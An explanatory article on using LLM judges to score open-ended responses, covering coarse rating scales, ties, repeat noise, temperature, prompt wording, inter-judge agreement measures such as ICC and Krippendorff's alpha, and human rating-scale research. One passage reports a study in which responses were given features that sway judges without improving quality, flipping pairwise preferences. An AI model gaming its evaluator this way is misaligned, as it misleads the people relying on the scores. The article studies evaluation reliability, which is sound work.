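# Scoring open-ended responses with LLM judges on coarse rating scales: ties, judge disagreement and rank correlation

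## How an LLM judge turns a response into a score

An LLM judge is a large language model (LLM) that an evaluator prompts to score or compare text written by other models. Evaluators use LLM judges when answers are free text and there are too many for people to read. Very often they ask for scores on a coarse scale, which has only a few levels, such as pass or fail, or whole numbers from 0 to 5. A coarse scale is easy to explain and its scores are easy to read, but it loses information. Whether that matters depends on how the evaluator uses the scores.

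### Why open-ended responses need a judge

Free text is harder to score automatically than multiple-choice answers because two good responses may share hardly any words. *Simpler Is Better for Autograders* (Dev, Paskov et al., 2026), a RAND report, points out that string matching can break on variations in phrasing or formatting. The older metrics BLEU and ROUGE count the words and phrases that a text shares with a reference text. They often miss fluency, coherence and creativity, according to the survey *LLMs-as-Judges* (Li, Dong et al., 2024). Overlap metrics have some use for comparing systems, where a system is a model, or one configuration of a model, whose responses an evaluator scores and averages. *Prosa* (Malaquias Junior, Bonás et al., 2026), which introduces a benchmark of Brazilian Portuguese chats, reports that these metrics separate bad systems from good ones but fail to rank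 the good ones.

Expert human graders avoid these problems but take more time and money. Dev and colleagues compared five ways of building an LLM grader on four benchmarks that experts had graded. The simplest method gives the judge a single rubric, a written set of criteria. In several cases it was at least as accurate as non-expert human graders, and it took less than a thousandth of the time and money.

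### From prompt to number

The judge receives the original prompt, the response, the criteria, the scale and sometimes a reference answer. It returns a score or a preference, often with an explanation, but only the score or preference is used in the statistics.

Inspect is the UK AI Security Institute's evaluation software. According to *Model Grading*, the documentation page for its built-in graders, the software fills a template with the question, the submitted answer, a criterion such as "The answer should name Paris as the capital of France", and instructions. The instructions tell the judge to reason first and finish with "GRADE: C" for correct or "GRADE: I" for incorrect. A pattern-matching rule then extracts the last grade in the judge's output, so an earlier grade quoted from the response does not count. If the rule finds no grade, the software marks the response as unscored and leaves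 it out of the average.

A converter turns the letters into 1 and 0. This step can cause unnoticed errors because, by default, the converter turns a label it does not recognise, such as "pass", into 0, as UK AISI's *Custom Scorers* explains. At default settings, the judge's grade for a borderline answer can also change from one run to the next.

### One response at a time, or two

In pointwise scoring, the judge sees one response at a time and gives it a score. In pairwise comparison, it sees two responses to the same prompt and says which is better or calls a tie. An evaluator can always derive comparisons from pointwise scores, but these may differ from the judge's pairwise verdicts. Li and colleagues observe that a response with a score of 5 may still lose to one with a score of 4 when the judge sees them side by side. Pairwise verdicts can also contradict each other. For example, a judge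 may prefer response A to B and B to C, but not A to C.

LLM judges often distinguish between two responses better when they compare them directly than when they score each one separately. *PersEvalBench* (2026) tested five judges on 403 pairs of responses, where only one response in each pair used the user's history appropriately. When the judges scored each response separately from 1 to 5, the appropriate response got the higher score in 63.0% of pairs. Nearly all the remaining pairs were ties, which are common on coarse scales. When the judges compared the two responses directly, they chose the appropriate one 89.0% of the time.

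Pairwise comparison of 16 systems takes 120 comparisons per prompt if every system is compared with every other, while pointwise scoring takes 16 scores. *SCAN* (2025) avoids pairwise comparison for this reason, but other benchmarks keep it and compare each system with one fixed baseline. Pairwise results also depend on the order in which the responses appear. In *Ask Which, Not How Good*, Anand (2026) compared 12 systems with a baseline on 24 prompts, using four judges and showing each pair in both orders. Systems won 8.6 percentage points more often when they appeared first than when they appeared second. Running both orders balances this out but doubles the number of calls.

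Pairwise verdicts also seem easier to manipulate. In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) gave responses features that appeal to a judge without improving quality. Pairwise preferences flipped in about 35% of cases, compared with 9% for absolute scores. Some of that gap may come from the coarse scale, since a change that reverses a close comparison can be too small to move a score to the next level. Pairwise judging also needs a second response to compare with, which some settings don't have.

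### One overall score, or many yes/no questions

An LLM judge can rate the whole response with a single holistic score, or the criteria can be broken into yes/no questions and the answers counted. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) calls such questions atomic and places analytic rubrics, which score several dimensions of quality separately, between these two extremes. HealthBench, a medical benchmark, has 48,562 yes/no criteria written by physicians.

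Malaquias Junior and colleagues tried both methods on the same 1,000 conversations, with 16 systems and three judges from different model families. For the holistic method, the judge read a checklist and then gave one score from 1 to 10. For the other, it answered yes or no to each criterion, about 13 per conversation, and each system's score was

100 × (criteria passed) / (criteria asked).

Thirteen yes/no answers can add up to 14 different totals, so the sum is much less coarse than any single answer. Under holistic scoring, the two judges that differed most gave the same rank to only 7 of the 16 systems. Under yes/no scoring, the figure was 14 of 16, and it reached 16 after a filter removed about a third of the criteria. The unfiltered figure is safer, because the filter used the same judges' verdicts about the same systems.

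In *OpenBioRQ* (2026), a benchmark of unsolved biomedical questions, the Spearman correlation between judges rose from 0.35 to 0.82 when a fixed checklist for each question replaced free-form scores. Spearman correlation measures how similarly the judges rank the responses.

Both results concern agreement between judges. Accuracy against trusted labels is another matter, and on that the evidence for splitting up the judgment is much weaker:

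- *Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels* (2026) compared a holistic rubric with a method that checks the parts of a response separately. On the question-answering dataset ASQA the holistic rubric was more accurate for all four judges, by 7.25 to 15.5 points, with the gap concentrated in partially supported answers. On another dataset the piecemeal method did at least as well.
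- Dev and colleagues found that splitting up the criteria consistently did worse than simpler approaches.
- *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement* (2026) found no consistent advantage for analytic rubrics in matching human judgments.

These findings are compatible with the gains in agreement. A shared checklist has every judge answer the same questions, which should make their scores more similar whether or not those questions together measure quality.

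### The scales in use

The coarsest scale is pass/fail, and the prompt's wording determines what counts as a pass. In a judge prompt from *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026), only a complete and accurate answer gets a 1. Partially correct answers and refusals get a 0, and the judge can return "needs review" when the evidence is inconclusive. Inspect has an option for partial credit, which makes a three-level scale of 0, 0.5 and 1.

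Longer scales tend to go with broader questions. The judge prompts tested in *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Subasic, Levert and colleagues, 2026) use yes or no for a single trait of a dialogue, 1 to 5 for the correctness of an answer, and 1 to 10 for general quality. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026) compares score ranges of 1 to 7, −3 to 3, 0 to 1 and 0 to 100.

The number of levels in a scale depends on more than its range. A 0-to-5 scale has six levels if the judge must answer in whole numbers. *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) allowed fractions, so its 0-to-5 scale could have many more. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026), the judge could use the whole range from 0 to 100 but gave only about 20 different values.

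Many evaluators describe each level of the rating scale in words. The scale below paraphrases a factuality rubric from *Can We Trust the Judges?* (2026). With this rubric, the judge also sees a reference answer that counts as a 5.

| Score | Description |
|---|---|
| 5 | Entirely accurate and complete, with nothing invented |
| 4 | Accurate and mostly complete; very minor omissions |
| 3 | Mostly correct, with some errors, gaps or unsupported claims |
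| 2 | Several errors, significant omissions or misleading statements |
| 1 | Mostly wrong or misleading, with much invented |

The descriptions put the levels in order but do not make the step from 2 to 3 the same size as the step from 4 to 5. Anyone who averages the scores treats these steps as equal.

### Three uses of a score

The most familiar use of these scores is to compare systems by their averages over many prompts. A paper might report that a new method scores 7.4 on MT-Bench, a benchmark with a 1-to-10 scale, up from 7.2 for the old one. To compare such gains across benchmarks, Anand converts them to a 0-to-5 scale by multiplying each gain by 5 and dividing by the range of the original scale. The 0.2-point gain on MT-Bench becomes 0.2 × 5/9, or about 0.11 points. The median of 60 published improvements was 0.28 points after this conversion, far less than one level.

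Averages can reveal differences that small only if the errors on individual responses largely cancel. If a judge scores every system too low by the same amount, the differences between their averages stay the same. But if it consistently favors one system's style, that system's average will be too high relative to the others, and adding prompts will not remove the error.

Best-of-n selection picks the best of several candidate responses to one prompt, so only the order of the candidates within that prompt matters. Landesberg had a judge score four candidates for each of 5,000 prompts and found that 74% of the variance in its scores was between prompts, with some prompts drawing low scores for every candidate. This variation doesn't help in choosing among the four. If two candidates tie for the top score, the choice between them is random.

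The third use is to pass or fail a single response. *Counterfactual Pairwise Augmentation Improves Small Pointwise LLM Judges* (2026) uses a judge as a gate at each step of an AI agent's work. Evaluators can also set a threshold on a longer scale, as in the 0-to-5 setup of *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026), which mirrors a process of repeated revision. The decision depends on the absolute score because there is no other response to compare and no average to smooth out errors. This makes it sensitive to the judge's severity, which is its consistent tendency to score lower or higher than other judges.

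In *Rubrics Carry the Standard* (2026), three Claude models used as judges differed mainly in severity, meaning how readily they gave the top score. When they scored reports on a generic 1-to-5 scale and only a 5 counted as a pass, Haiku passed 12.5% of the correct reports, Sonnet 56.2% and Opus 79.2%. With six handwritten yes/no checks instead, all three passed between 95.8% and 100% of them.

### Ten responses, three judges

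In an invented example, three judges score the same ten responses to one prompt in whole numbers from 0 to 5.

| Response | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | 5 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 2 | 5 | 1 |
| Judge B | 5 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 5 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Judge C | 4 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 0 |

Judges A and B disagree on only three responses. They differ by one level on the fourth and seventh, but A gives the ninth a 5 and B gives it a 1. B may have caught an invented source that A missed, or B may have misread the question. We can't tell which from the scores alone.

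Judge C scores every response exactly one level lower than Judge A, so it puts the ten responses in the same order. Both judges rank the first and ninth responses highest. With a pass mark of 4, however, the second response passes with A and fails with C. Judge B ranks the first and seventh responses highest and would fail the ninth.

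## Why a coarse scale makes repeated scores steadier, and when it does not

An LLM judge can give the same response different scores on different runs, even with the same prompt and settings. On a coarse scale, repeated scores differ less often because there are fewer possible scores, but when they do differ, the gap is larger. A coarse scale can therefore make repeated scores match more often while also increasing their variance.

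### A simple model of rounding

Suppose that a judge forms an impression of a response's quality, that the impression includes some random noise, and that the judge reports the nearest level:

score = (quality + noise), rounded to the nearest level

Suppose a scale from 0 to 1 has five levels: 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. The boundaries lie halfway between them, at 0.125, 0.375, 0.625 and 0.875. Suppose also that the noise is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.06.

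A response with a quality of 0.5 is in the middle of the range that rounds to 0.5. Most of the judge's impressions of it fall between 0.4 and 0.6, so rounding usually removes the noise, and two scorings match about 93% of the time. A response with a quality of 0.625 is on the boundary between two levels, so the same noise sends half of its scores to 0.5 and half to 0.75. Two scorings then match only half the time, and when they don't match, they differ by 0.25, about four times the standard deviation of the noise.

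Both effects appear in the invented example of ten responses if we treat Judge B's scores as a second run of Judge A. With a pass mark of 4, the seventh response passes on both runs, although its scores of 4 and 5 differ by one level. The fourth response's scores also differ by one level, but it passes on one run and fails on the other.

Choi, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, use a more general version of this model, which comes from educational testing. In their version the boundaries need not be evenly spaced. If θ is the quality of a response and β is the boundary below level k, the chance of a score of at least k is

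1 / (1 + e^(−α(θ − β)))

The parameter α is larger when the judge is less noisy. A judge that readily gives the top score has a low top boundary, and a judge that never uses the bottom two levels of a five-level scale effectively has a three-level scale.

Both versions assume that the judge's impression does not depend on the scale, which is only roughly true. In *Same Judgement, Different Scores* (2026), changing only the numbers on the scale lowered the normalized score on one benchmark by 7.5 points.

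### Match rate and variance

The overall effect of rounding depends on how many responses are near a boundary. As a starting point, assume quality is uniformly distributed from 0 to 1. Let s be the standard deviation of the noise and h the step between levels.

Two impressions of the same response differ only because of noise, and the average gap between them is 2s/√π, or 0.068 when s = 0.06. The two impressions get different scores if a boundary lies between them. Because quality is uniformly distributed over a range of length 1, the chance that a given boundary falls in the gap equals the gap's length, which averages 0.068.

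A five-level scale has four boundaries, so two scorings differ about 4 × 0.068 = 27% of the time and match 73%. A three-level scale has two boundaries, so they match 86% of the time. On a scale of whole numbers from 0 to 100, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the step h is only 0.01 and a typical gap spans several levels. The chance of a match is then about h/(2s√π), or 5%.

The variance of a judge's repeated scores is half the mean squared difference between two scorings. When steps are wide, scorings that differ almost always differ by one step, so the squared difference is h². There are 1/h boundaries, and each separates the two scorings with probability 2s/√π. The average repeat variance is therefore

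½ × (1/h) × (2s/√π) × h² = hs/√π

| Scale | Step h | Two scorings match | Average repeat variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 100, whole numbers | 0.01 | 5% | 0.0036 |
| Five levels | 0.25 | 73% | 0.0085 |
| Three levels | 0.5 | 86% | 0.017 |
| Pass/fail | 1 | 93% | 0.034 |

The first variance is s², since rounding to such small steps adds almost nothing. All the figures omit a small effect at the ends of the range, where scores cannot go below 0 or above 1.

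Moving from 101 levels to three raises the match rate from 5% to 86% but makes the variance almost five times as large. The variance rises because the squared size of the mismatches grows faster than their frequency falls. Doubling the step between levels halves the number of boundaries but quadruples the squared size of each jump.

If quality is evenly spread, rounding cannot lower the average variance at any step size h. Suppose two impressions differ by d, which is n whole steps plus a fraction f of a step. After rounding, they differ by n steps with probability 1 − f and by n + 1 steps with probability f. The mean squared difference is then d² + h²f(1 − f), which is at least d².

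### When the variance does fall

Real responses are rarely spread evenly, and rounding can lower the variance if most of them are far from the boundaries. On the five-level scale in the example, a response has to be about 0.1 or more from the nearest boundary before its repeat variance drops below 0.0036, the variance of the unrounded impressions. Only about a quarter of the range is that far away. On the three-level scale, rounding lowers the variance over more of the range, but a response right on a boundary has a variance of 0.0625, about 17 times the unrounded variance.

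Coarse scales suit questions with naturally distinct answers. If a response either names the right capital or doesn't, almost no responses fall near the boundary, and pass/fail scoring loses little information. An essay's coherence is harder to divide this way, and many essays will probably fall near the boundary wherever the evaluator puts it.

The variance can also fall if a coarse scale makes the judge less noisy. Three levels are easier to describe clearly than 101, and a clear description may give the judge a firmer standard to apply. But the reduction in noise has to be large. In the example, the noise would have to fall from 0.06 to about 0.026 to bring the average variance on five levels back to 0.0036. We can't use the rounding model to check whether written descriptions reduce the noise that much, because the noise is an input to the model.

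### Real differences disappear too

A judge that gave every response a 3 would have no repeat noise and would be useless. Low variance matters only in relation to the differences between responses that the scores pick up. A better measure is the real share of variance:

variance between responses' long-run average scores / total variance of scores

In the example, the real share is 96% on the 0-to-100 scale, 91% with five levels, and 86% with either three levels or pass/fail. By this measure the coarser scales are less reliable, although repeated scores match far more often on them.

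Even this ratio makes coarse scales look better than they are, because it includes every steady difference between scores, whether or not it matches the difference in quality. On three levels, responses with qualities of 0.35 and 0.65 usually both get 0.5, so a difference of 0.3 disappears. Responses with qualities of 0.15 and 0.35 usually get 0 and 0.5, so a difference of 0.2 grows to 0.5. The squared correlation between score and quality accounts for this distortion, and it falls from 96% on the finest scale to 91% with five levels, 81% with three and 73% with pass/fail.

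The real share also depends on which responses the judge scores. If quality in the example runs only from 0.4 to 0.6, the real share on the 0-to-100 scale drops from 96% to 48%, with the same judge and the same noise. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (Zhu, 2026) reports a similar effect on a related reliability coefficient for yes/no checklists. In a simulation that held the judge's error rate at 4.72% and changed only how much the responses varied, the coefficient ranged from 0.01 to 0.68.

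This is a problem for anyone who uses such a ratio to test the judge. Choi and colleagues estimate a similar ratio for seven judges and treat a value below 0.7 as a sign that a model is fundamentally unsuited to judging. Zhu objects that a low value may only mean that the responses were similar. This seems right, so reports should give the spread of the responses alongside any reliability figure.

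### How noisy judges are in practice

Two studies measured repeat noise in pointwise scores, and their results seem at first to conflict on how serious it is. Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, had two small OpenAI models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, score two responses to each of 29 tasks on a scale from 1 to 10. Each judge scored each response 50 times. Noise made up 44.7% of the variance in the scores.

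Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, had 12 judges score 977 Portuguese essays three times each. Each time, a judge gave an essay five scores on six-level scales, which added up to a total from 0 to 1,000. Repeat noise accounted for 7.8% of the variance in the totals, differences between essays on the same topic for 56.7%, and differences in the judges' severity for 16.7%. The rest came mostly from judges disagreeing about particular essays.

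The noise was similar in both studies relative to the scoring range. Its standard deviation was about 0.60 points in Yagubyan's study, or 0.067 of the range from 1 to 10, which is close to the 0.06 in the example. In Sunkavalli's study it was about 43 points, or 0.043 of the range. The studies differed most in how widely the responses varied in quality. Yagubyan deliberately chose pairs of strong responses, whose scores averaged 9.3 and 9.4, whereas Sunkavalli picked essays from across the range of human scores. If Yagubyan's responses had been spread evenly from 1 to 10, the same amount of noise would have made up about 5% of the variance. The 44.7% figure is relevant to anyone comparing responses of similar quality, but it doesn't describe LLM judges in general.

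Coarse labels don't guarantee steady results either. Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025), in *Rating Roulette*, ran three open-weight judges three times on identical prompts. They measured each judge's agreement with itself using Krippendorff's alpha:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. Researchers commonly look for at least 0.8.

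| Judge | Is the summary consistent with its source? (yes/no) | Which MT-Bench conversation is better? (A, B or tie) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.33 | 0.27 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (distilled) | 0.63 | 0.51 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.79 | 0.56 |

Qwen3 was the steadiest of the three models, but it gave the same MT-Bench verdict on all three runs in only 61.3% of cases. All three models are now old, and Haldar and Hockenmaier found that newer and larger models tended to be steadier.

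Alpha is stricter than a match rate because it corrects for chance agreement, which rises as the number of levels falls. With two equally common labels, two random scorings match half the time. If one label makes up 95% of the scores, they match 90.5% of the time, so a match rate of 90% is slightly worse than chance.

For yes/no labels, alpha is also essentially the same as the real share of variance. That share is 86% for the pass/fail scale in the example, but between 33% and 79% for these judges. Either their scores were noisier or many of the summaries were close to the pass/fail boundary.

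There is good evidence that noise is concentrated in borderline cases. Pairwise verdicts are a coarse scale too, since the judge can only answer A, B or tie. When Yagubyan repeated each pairwise comparison 50 times, an average of 13.6% of verdicts went against the majority for that question. But the questions fell into two groups, and the average was 2.9% for 14 of them and 23.6% for the other 15. Some of this disagreement may be position bias rather than noise, because the order of the responses varied between trials.

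Ayyagari (2026), in *Pinned and Still Unstable*, kept the order fixed and found the same pattern. Gemini 2.5 Pro compared ten systems with a baseline on the 500 prompts of the Arena-Hard benchmark, and each comparison was run ten times. Two runs of the same comparison gave different verdicts 4.9% of the time. All of these disagreements came from about one comparison in eight, and within that group two runs differed about 40% of the time. The rounding model predicts 50% for a response exactly on a boundary.

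### What temperature changes

Much of the variation between repeated scores comes from the judge model's temperature, which the evaluator controls. Temperature determines how randomly the model picks each next word or word fragment. At temperature 0, it should in principle always pick the most likely one.

Sunkavalli ran the main essay study at a temperature of 0.7 and then repeated part of it at 0. Depending on the judge, the higher temperature accounted for 38% to 100% of the variance across repeated scores. In *Detecting and Controlling Sycophancy with Cascading Linear Features* (2026), a judge scored 30 responses five times at each of three temperatures. The standard deviation of a response's five scores averaged 0.07 at temperature 0, 0.59 at 0.5 and 1.01 at 1.0. The rank correlation between the judge's average scores and the true levels stayed near 0.88 at all three temperatures, but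 this was an easy test because the responses came from three widely separated levels.

Setting the temperature to 0 doesn't always remove the noise. In Yagubyan's study, it cut the share of minority verdicts from 13.3% to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini, but only from 13.9% to 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini. Ayyagari ran all judges at 0, and the share of verdicts that changed between runs still ranged from 0.13% (Claude Haiku 4.5) to 5–10% (Claude Sonnet 4.5). Ayyagari did not isolate the cause, but one likely source is tiny arithmetic differences that depend on which other requests the server is handling.

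Turning off random sampling may make judges less accurate, but the evidence is weak. Haldar and Hockenmaier found that all three of their judges matched human labels slightly less well with sampling off. The drops were 0.7, 0.5 and 0.2 percentage points, none larger than the standard deviation between ordinary runs.

Temperature has little effect on severity. In Sunkavalli's study, no judge's average score moved by more than 9 points out of 1,000 between temperatures of 0 and 0.7, while the most lenient and most severe judges differed by 219 points. A judge at temperature 0 can give almost the same score every time and still be far too harsh, and averaging its repeated scores won't correct that.

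### When the wording changes instead

Perfect repeatability at temperature 0 can also hide borderline cases. A response near the boundary between two scores may get the same score on every run, then a different one after a small change to the prompt. *JudgeSense* (Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang, 2026) tested this with 25 judges, all but one at temperature 0. The judges answered each item under two instructions that asked for the same thing in different words, and also twice under identical instructions. When rating 250 summaries from 1 to 5 for coherence, Llama 3 8B repeated all its scores under identical instructions, but only 67% of them when the wording changed.

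To separate sensitivity to wording from repeat noise, Bellibatlu and colleagues subtracted one match rate from the other:

wording effect = match rate across wordings − match rate across identical repeats

The analysis excludes results where a judge matched itself less than 90% of the time on identical prompts, because agreement has less room to fall when a judge is already inconsistent. For the 19 judges that remained on the coherence task, rewording lowered agreement by an average of about 18 percentage points (−0.181). On a task with yes/no answers about factual accuracy, it lowered agreement by 5.7 points.

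Much of that difference comes from the scale. When Bellibatlu and colleagues converted the coherence scores to two levels, with 4 and 5 as high and 1 to 3 as low, the effect shrank by 59%, to −0.074. They converted the scores after the judges had finished, so the judges' impressions could not have changed and the whole reduction is due to rounding.

If quality is evenly spread, the rounding model predicts a reduction of about 75%, because going from five levels to two removes three of the four boundaries. The observed reduction may have been smaller because the remaining boundary was between 3 and 4. The most common human rating was 4, so many responses were probably close to that boundary. A different boundary would have given a different reduction.

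Scores on the two-level scale changed less often, but their variance was not lower, because every change covers the whole range. Most changes on the five-level scale were by one level, a quarter of the range. If we treat all the five-level changes as one-level changes, they contribute 0.181 × 0.25² = 0.011 to the mean squared difference. The two-level changes contribute 0.074 × 1² = 0.074, more than six times as much.

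For the same reason, a small effect of new wording on the yes/no task may mean that the judge is steady, or only that the scale is too coarse to show the change. Bellibatlu and colleagues point out that if new wording moves a judge from a confident yes to a hesitant one, the recorded answer stays the same, while a similar shift on a five-level scale could change the score.

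## What experiments with different scales have found

Experiments are needed to show whether a different scale makes the judge itself more or less accurate, because the rounding model cannot. Psychologists have run such experiments on people for about a century. Fewer have been run on LLM judges, and much of their apparent disagreement arises because they measure different things.

### Human raters do better with more levels, up to about seven

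Preston and Colman (2000), in *Optimal number of response categories in rating scales*, had 149 people, mostly students, rate the service at a shop or restaurant they had visited. Everyone answered the same five questions, about matters such as promptness and cleanliness, on eleven scales. Ten of the scales had between 2 and 11 levels, and the other had 101. Between one and three weeks later, 129 of the raters repeated the ratings.

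| Levels | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 7 | 9 | 101 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation between first and second occasion | 0.88 | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.93 | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| Correlation of a rating with the total across all scales | 0.87 | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Correlation expected from rounding alone | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.94 | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 1.00 |

In the first row, the 2-level scale was significantly less repeatable than scales with 6 to 10 levels, and the 101-level scale was significantly less repeatable than those with 8 or 9. The 5-level scale did not differ significantly from any other. The second row compares a rating with the total of the same person's ratings of the same thing on all 11 scales. On this measure, the scales with 2, 3 and 4 levels were all significantly worse than the longer ones.

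The third row is a calculation, not data. Zhang (2023), in *Correlation Attenuation for Categorical Variables*, explains why sorting a continuous quantity into categories usually weakens its correlations. The ordinary correlation between two quantities X and Y is

correlation = covariance of X and Y / (standard deviation of X × standard deviation of Y)

Rounding X lowers its correlation with Y. If both are normally distributed and the levels are evenly spaced at the best width, rounding multiplies the correlation by the factor in the third row. For example, if a judge's unrounded impressions correlate 0.80 with expert ratings, its scores would correlate about 0.64 on a pass/fail scale, 0.72 with three levels, 0.77 with five and 0.78 with seven. Using five levels therefore avoids most of the loss that occurs with pass/fail scoring.

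The pass/fail figure applies when half the responses pass. If 90% pass, the factor drops from 0.80 to about 0.58 and the correlation to 0.47. This matters because many LLM judges give most responses a high score.

Adding up the answers to several questions makes up for some of the coarseness, because the total can take more values than a single answer. Five two-level answers, for example, have six possible totals. Preston and Colman also correlated each person's total over the five questions with an overall rating from 0 to 100. The correlations were 0.82 to 0.85 with two to four levels and 0.87 to 0.89 with more, and none of the differences was significant.

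Lozano, García-Cueto and Muñiz (2008) reached a similar conclusion by simulation in *Effect of the Number of Response Categories*. They generated answers to 30-question surveys with two to nine levels per question, varying the sample size and how strongly the questions correlated. Reliability and validity rose with the number of levels but hardly improved beyond seven. Lozano and colleagues recommended four to seven levels and warned against offering more than raters can tell apart.

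Most of the studies that Preston and Colman review put the best number of levels between five and ten. An exception is a 1971 study by Matell and Jacoby, which compared scales with 2 to 19 levels. It did not find that the number mattered, and concluded that two could be enough.

These results may not carry over to LLM judges, because boredom doesn't affect their answers to an eleventh questionnaire and a longer scale takes them no more effort. There may still be a limit on how finely a judge can discriminate. Landesberg's judge gave only about 20 different values on a 0-to-100 scale, so it may have been close to its limit.

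### Changing the range without changing the coarseness

Li and colleagues tested whether LLM judges match people better on some grading scales than on others. They took 25 items from each of six benchmarks, which cover tasks from detecting toxic text to rating summaries and chat answers. Twelve graduate students and six LLM judges scored all 150 items on scales of 0 to 5, 0 to 10 and 0 to 100. The judges ranged from GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash to the small Mistral 7B.

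They measured agreement with the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC), which is the share of the variance in scores that comes from real differences between items:

ICC = variance between items / (variance between items + variance between raters + leftover variance)

The variance between raters is their difference in severity. An ordinary correlation ignores severity, but the ICC falls if one rater is steadily harsher than another. To estimate it for n items and k raters, Li and colleagues use

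ICC = (M_I − M_E) / (M_I + (k − 1)M_E + (k/n)(M_R − M_E))

M_I is k times the variance of the items' average scores, and M_R is n times the variance of the raters' average scores. M_E is the mean square of what remains after removing both sets of averages.

In the example of ten responses, Judge C scores every response one level below Judge A, so their ordinary correlation is 1. Their ICC is 3.22 / (3.22 + 1) = 0.76, since M_I is 3.22, M_R is 5 and M_E is 0. Judges A and B have nearly the same average but differ by four levels on the ninth response, and their ICC is only 0.51.

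Li and colleagues compared the twelve people's average score for each item with the six judges' average. The ICC was 0.853 on the 0-to-5 scale, 0.805 on 0 to 10 and 0.840 on 0 to 100. They conclude that the 0-to-5 scale gives the best match between LLM judges and people.

Li and colleagues let all raters use fractions on every scale so that only the numeric range would vary. A judge that could give 3.7 out of 5 had about as many scores to choose from as one that could give 74 out of 100. Averaging several raters made the scores finer still. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about whether a coarse scale of six whole-number levels is better than one with eleven or 101.

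The best range also depended on the benchmark:

| Benchmark and task | ICC, 0 to 5 | ICC, 0 to 10 | ICC, 0 to 100 | Average gap on 0 to 5, as a share of the range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STS-B, sentence similarity | 0.905 | 0.878 | 0.928 | 0.102 |
| MoralChoice, moral decisions | 0.891 | 0.843 | 0.857 | 0.095 |
| ToxiGen, toxicity | 0.862 | 0.832 | 0.834 | 0.130 |
| SummEval, summaries | 0.582 | 0.463 | 0.567 | 0.100 |
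| TruthfulQA, truthfulness | 0.565 | 0.404 | 0.476 | 0.157 |
| MT-Bench, chat answers | 0.517 | 0.570 | 0.470 | 0.085 |

The 0-to-10 scale was the worst on five benchmarks and the best on MT-Bench, the one closest to ordinary open-ended chat. Each benchmark had only 25 items, so this is weak evidence. A rough 95% interval around an ICC of 0.57 would run from about 0.2 to 0.8. Comparisons between scales are somewhat more precise because they used the same items, but the reversal on MT-Bench could easily be chance.

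The last column shows a different problem. The judges' average scores were closer to the human averages on MT-Bench than on any other benchmark, yet MT-Bench had the lowest ICC of the six benchmarks. Like the real share of variance, the ICC falls when the items differ little, as they did there. Pooling the benchmarks raises it. On the 0-to-5 scale, the six judges' average score had an ICC-based reliability of 0.944 over all the benchmarks together, but only 0.632 on MT-Bench and 0.573 on SummEval.

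Temperature makes even the pooled result less certain. Li and colleagues repeated the comparison for Llama 3.3 70B and Gemini 2.5 Flash at four temperatures, and the 0-to-5 scale came first or tied for first in six of the eight cases. But Gemini's ICC on the 0-to-100 scale varied from 0.704 to 0.784 depending on the temperature, and that spread of 0.080 is larger than the 0.048 difference between the best and worst scales in the main result.

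Li and colleagues found that scoring ranges are not interchangeable. They had the same judge score the same items on all three ranges, then rescaled the scores to run from 0 to 1. The ICC across ranges averaged only 0.74 on MT-Bench, compared with 0.95 on ToxiGen. Some of the MT-Bench disagreement will be random variation between runs, because the judges ran at a temperature of 1.

### Precision rises with more levels, and matches become rarer

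Choi and colleagues did vary the number of levels. They used TopicalChat, a set of dialogues that judges rate for naturalness, coherence and how engaging they are, normally on three levels. Seven judges scored the dialogues on three-, five- and seven-level scales. Each judge saw four versions of the prompt: the original, one with typing errors, one with extra line breaks and one with a few synonyms. From the scores, Choi and colleagues estimated the quality that each judge perceived in each dialogue, and then calculated

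reliability = variance of the estimates / (variance of the estimates + average uncertainty of the estimates)

| Levels | Lowest reliability | Highest reliability |
|---|---|---|
| Three | 0.57 | 0.87 |
| Five | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| Seven | 0.81 | 0.97 |

Going from three levels to five raised the figure for all 21 combinations of judge and criterion. The largest gain was for GPT-4o on naturalness, from 0.57 to 0.95. Going from five to seven raised it in 13 cases, left it the same in two and lowered it in six. The biggest drop was for Llama 4 Maverick on naturalness, from 0.94 to 0.81.

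Part of the first gain follows almost automatically from having more levels. If a judge gives a dialogue the middle score under all four prompts, the model can only place its quality between two boundaries. With five levels, those boundaries are usually closer together, so the estimate is less uncertain. The calculation also uses only the judge's own scores, so a judge that measured the wrong thing precisely would still do well on it.

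Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues (2026) built *PersistBench* to test whether chat assistants misuse what they remember about a user, for example by bringing someone's schooling into a medical answer. To choose a scale for the severity of such failures, they had three judges score 30 samples with rubrics of five to ten points, then compared how well the judges agreed under each rubric.

| Points in rubric | Judges agreed exactly | Normalized spread between judges |
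|---|---|---|
| 5 | 40.0% | 0.073 |
| 6 | 34.5% | 0.095 |
| 7 | 33.3% | 0.080 |
| 8 | 10.0% | 0.113 |
| 9 | 6.7% | 0.096 |
| 10 | 13.3% | 0.088 |

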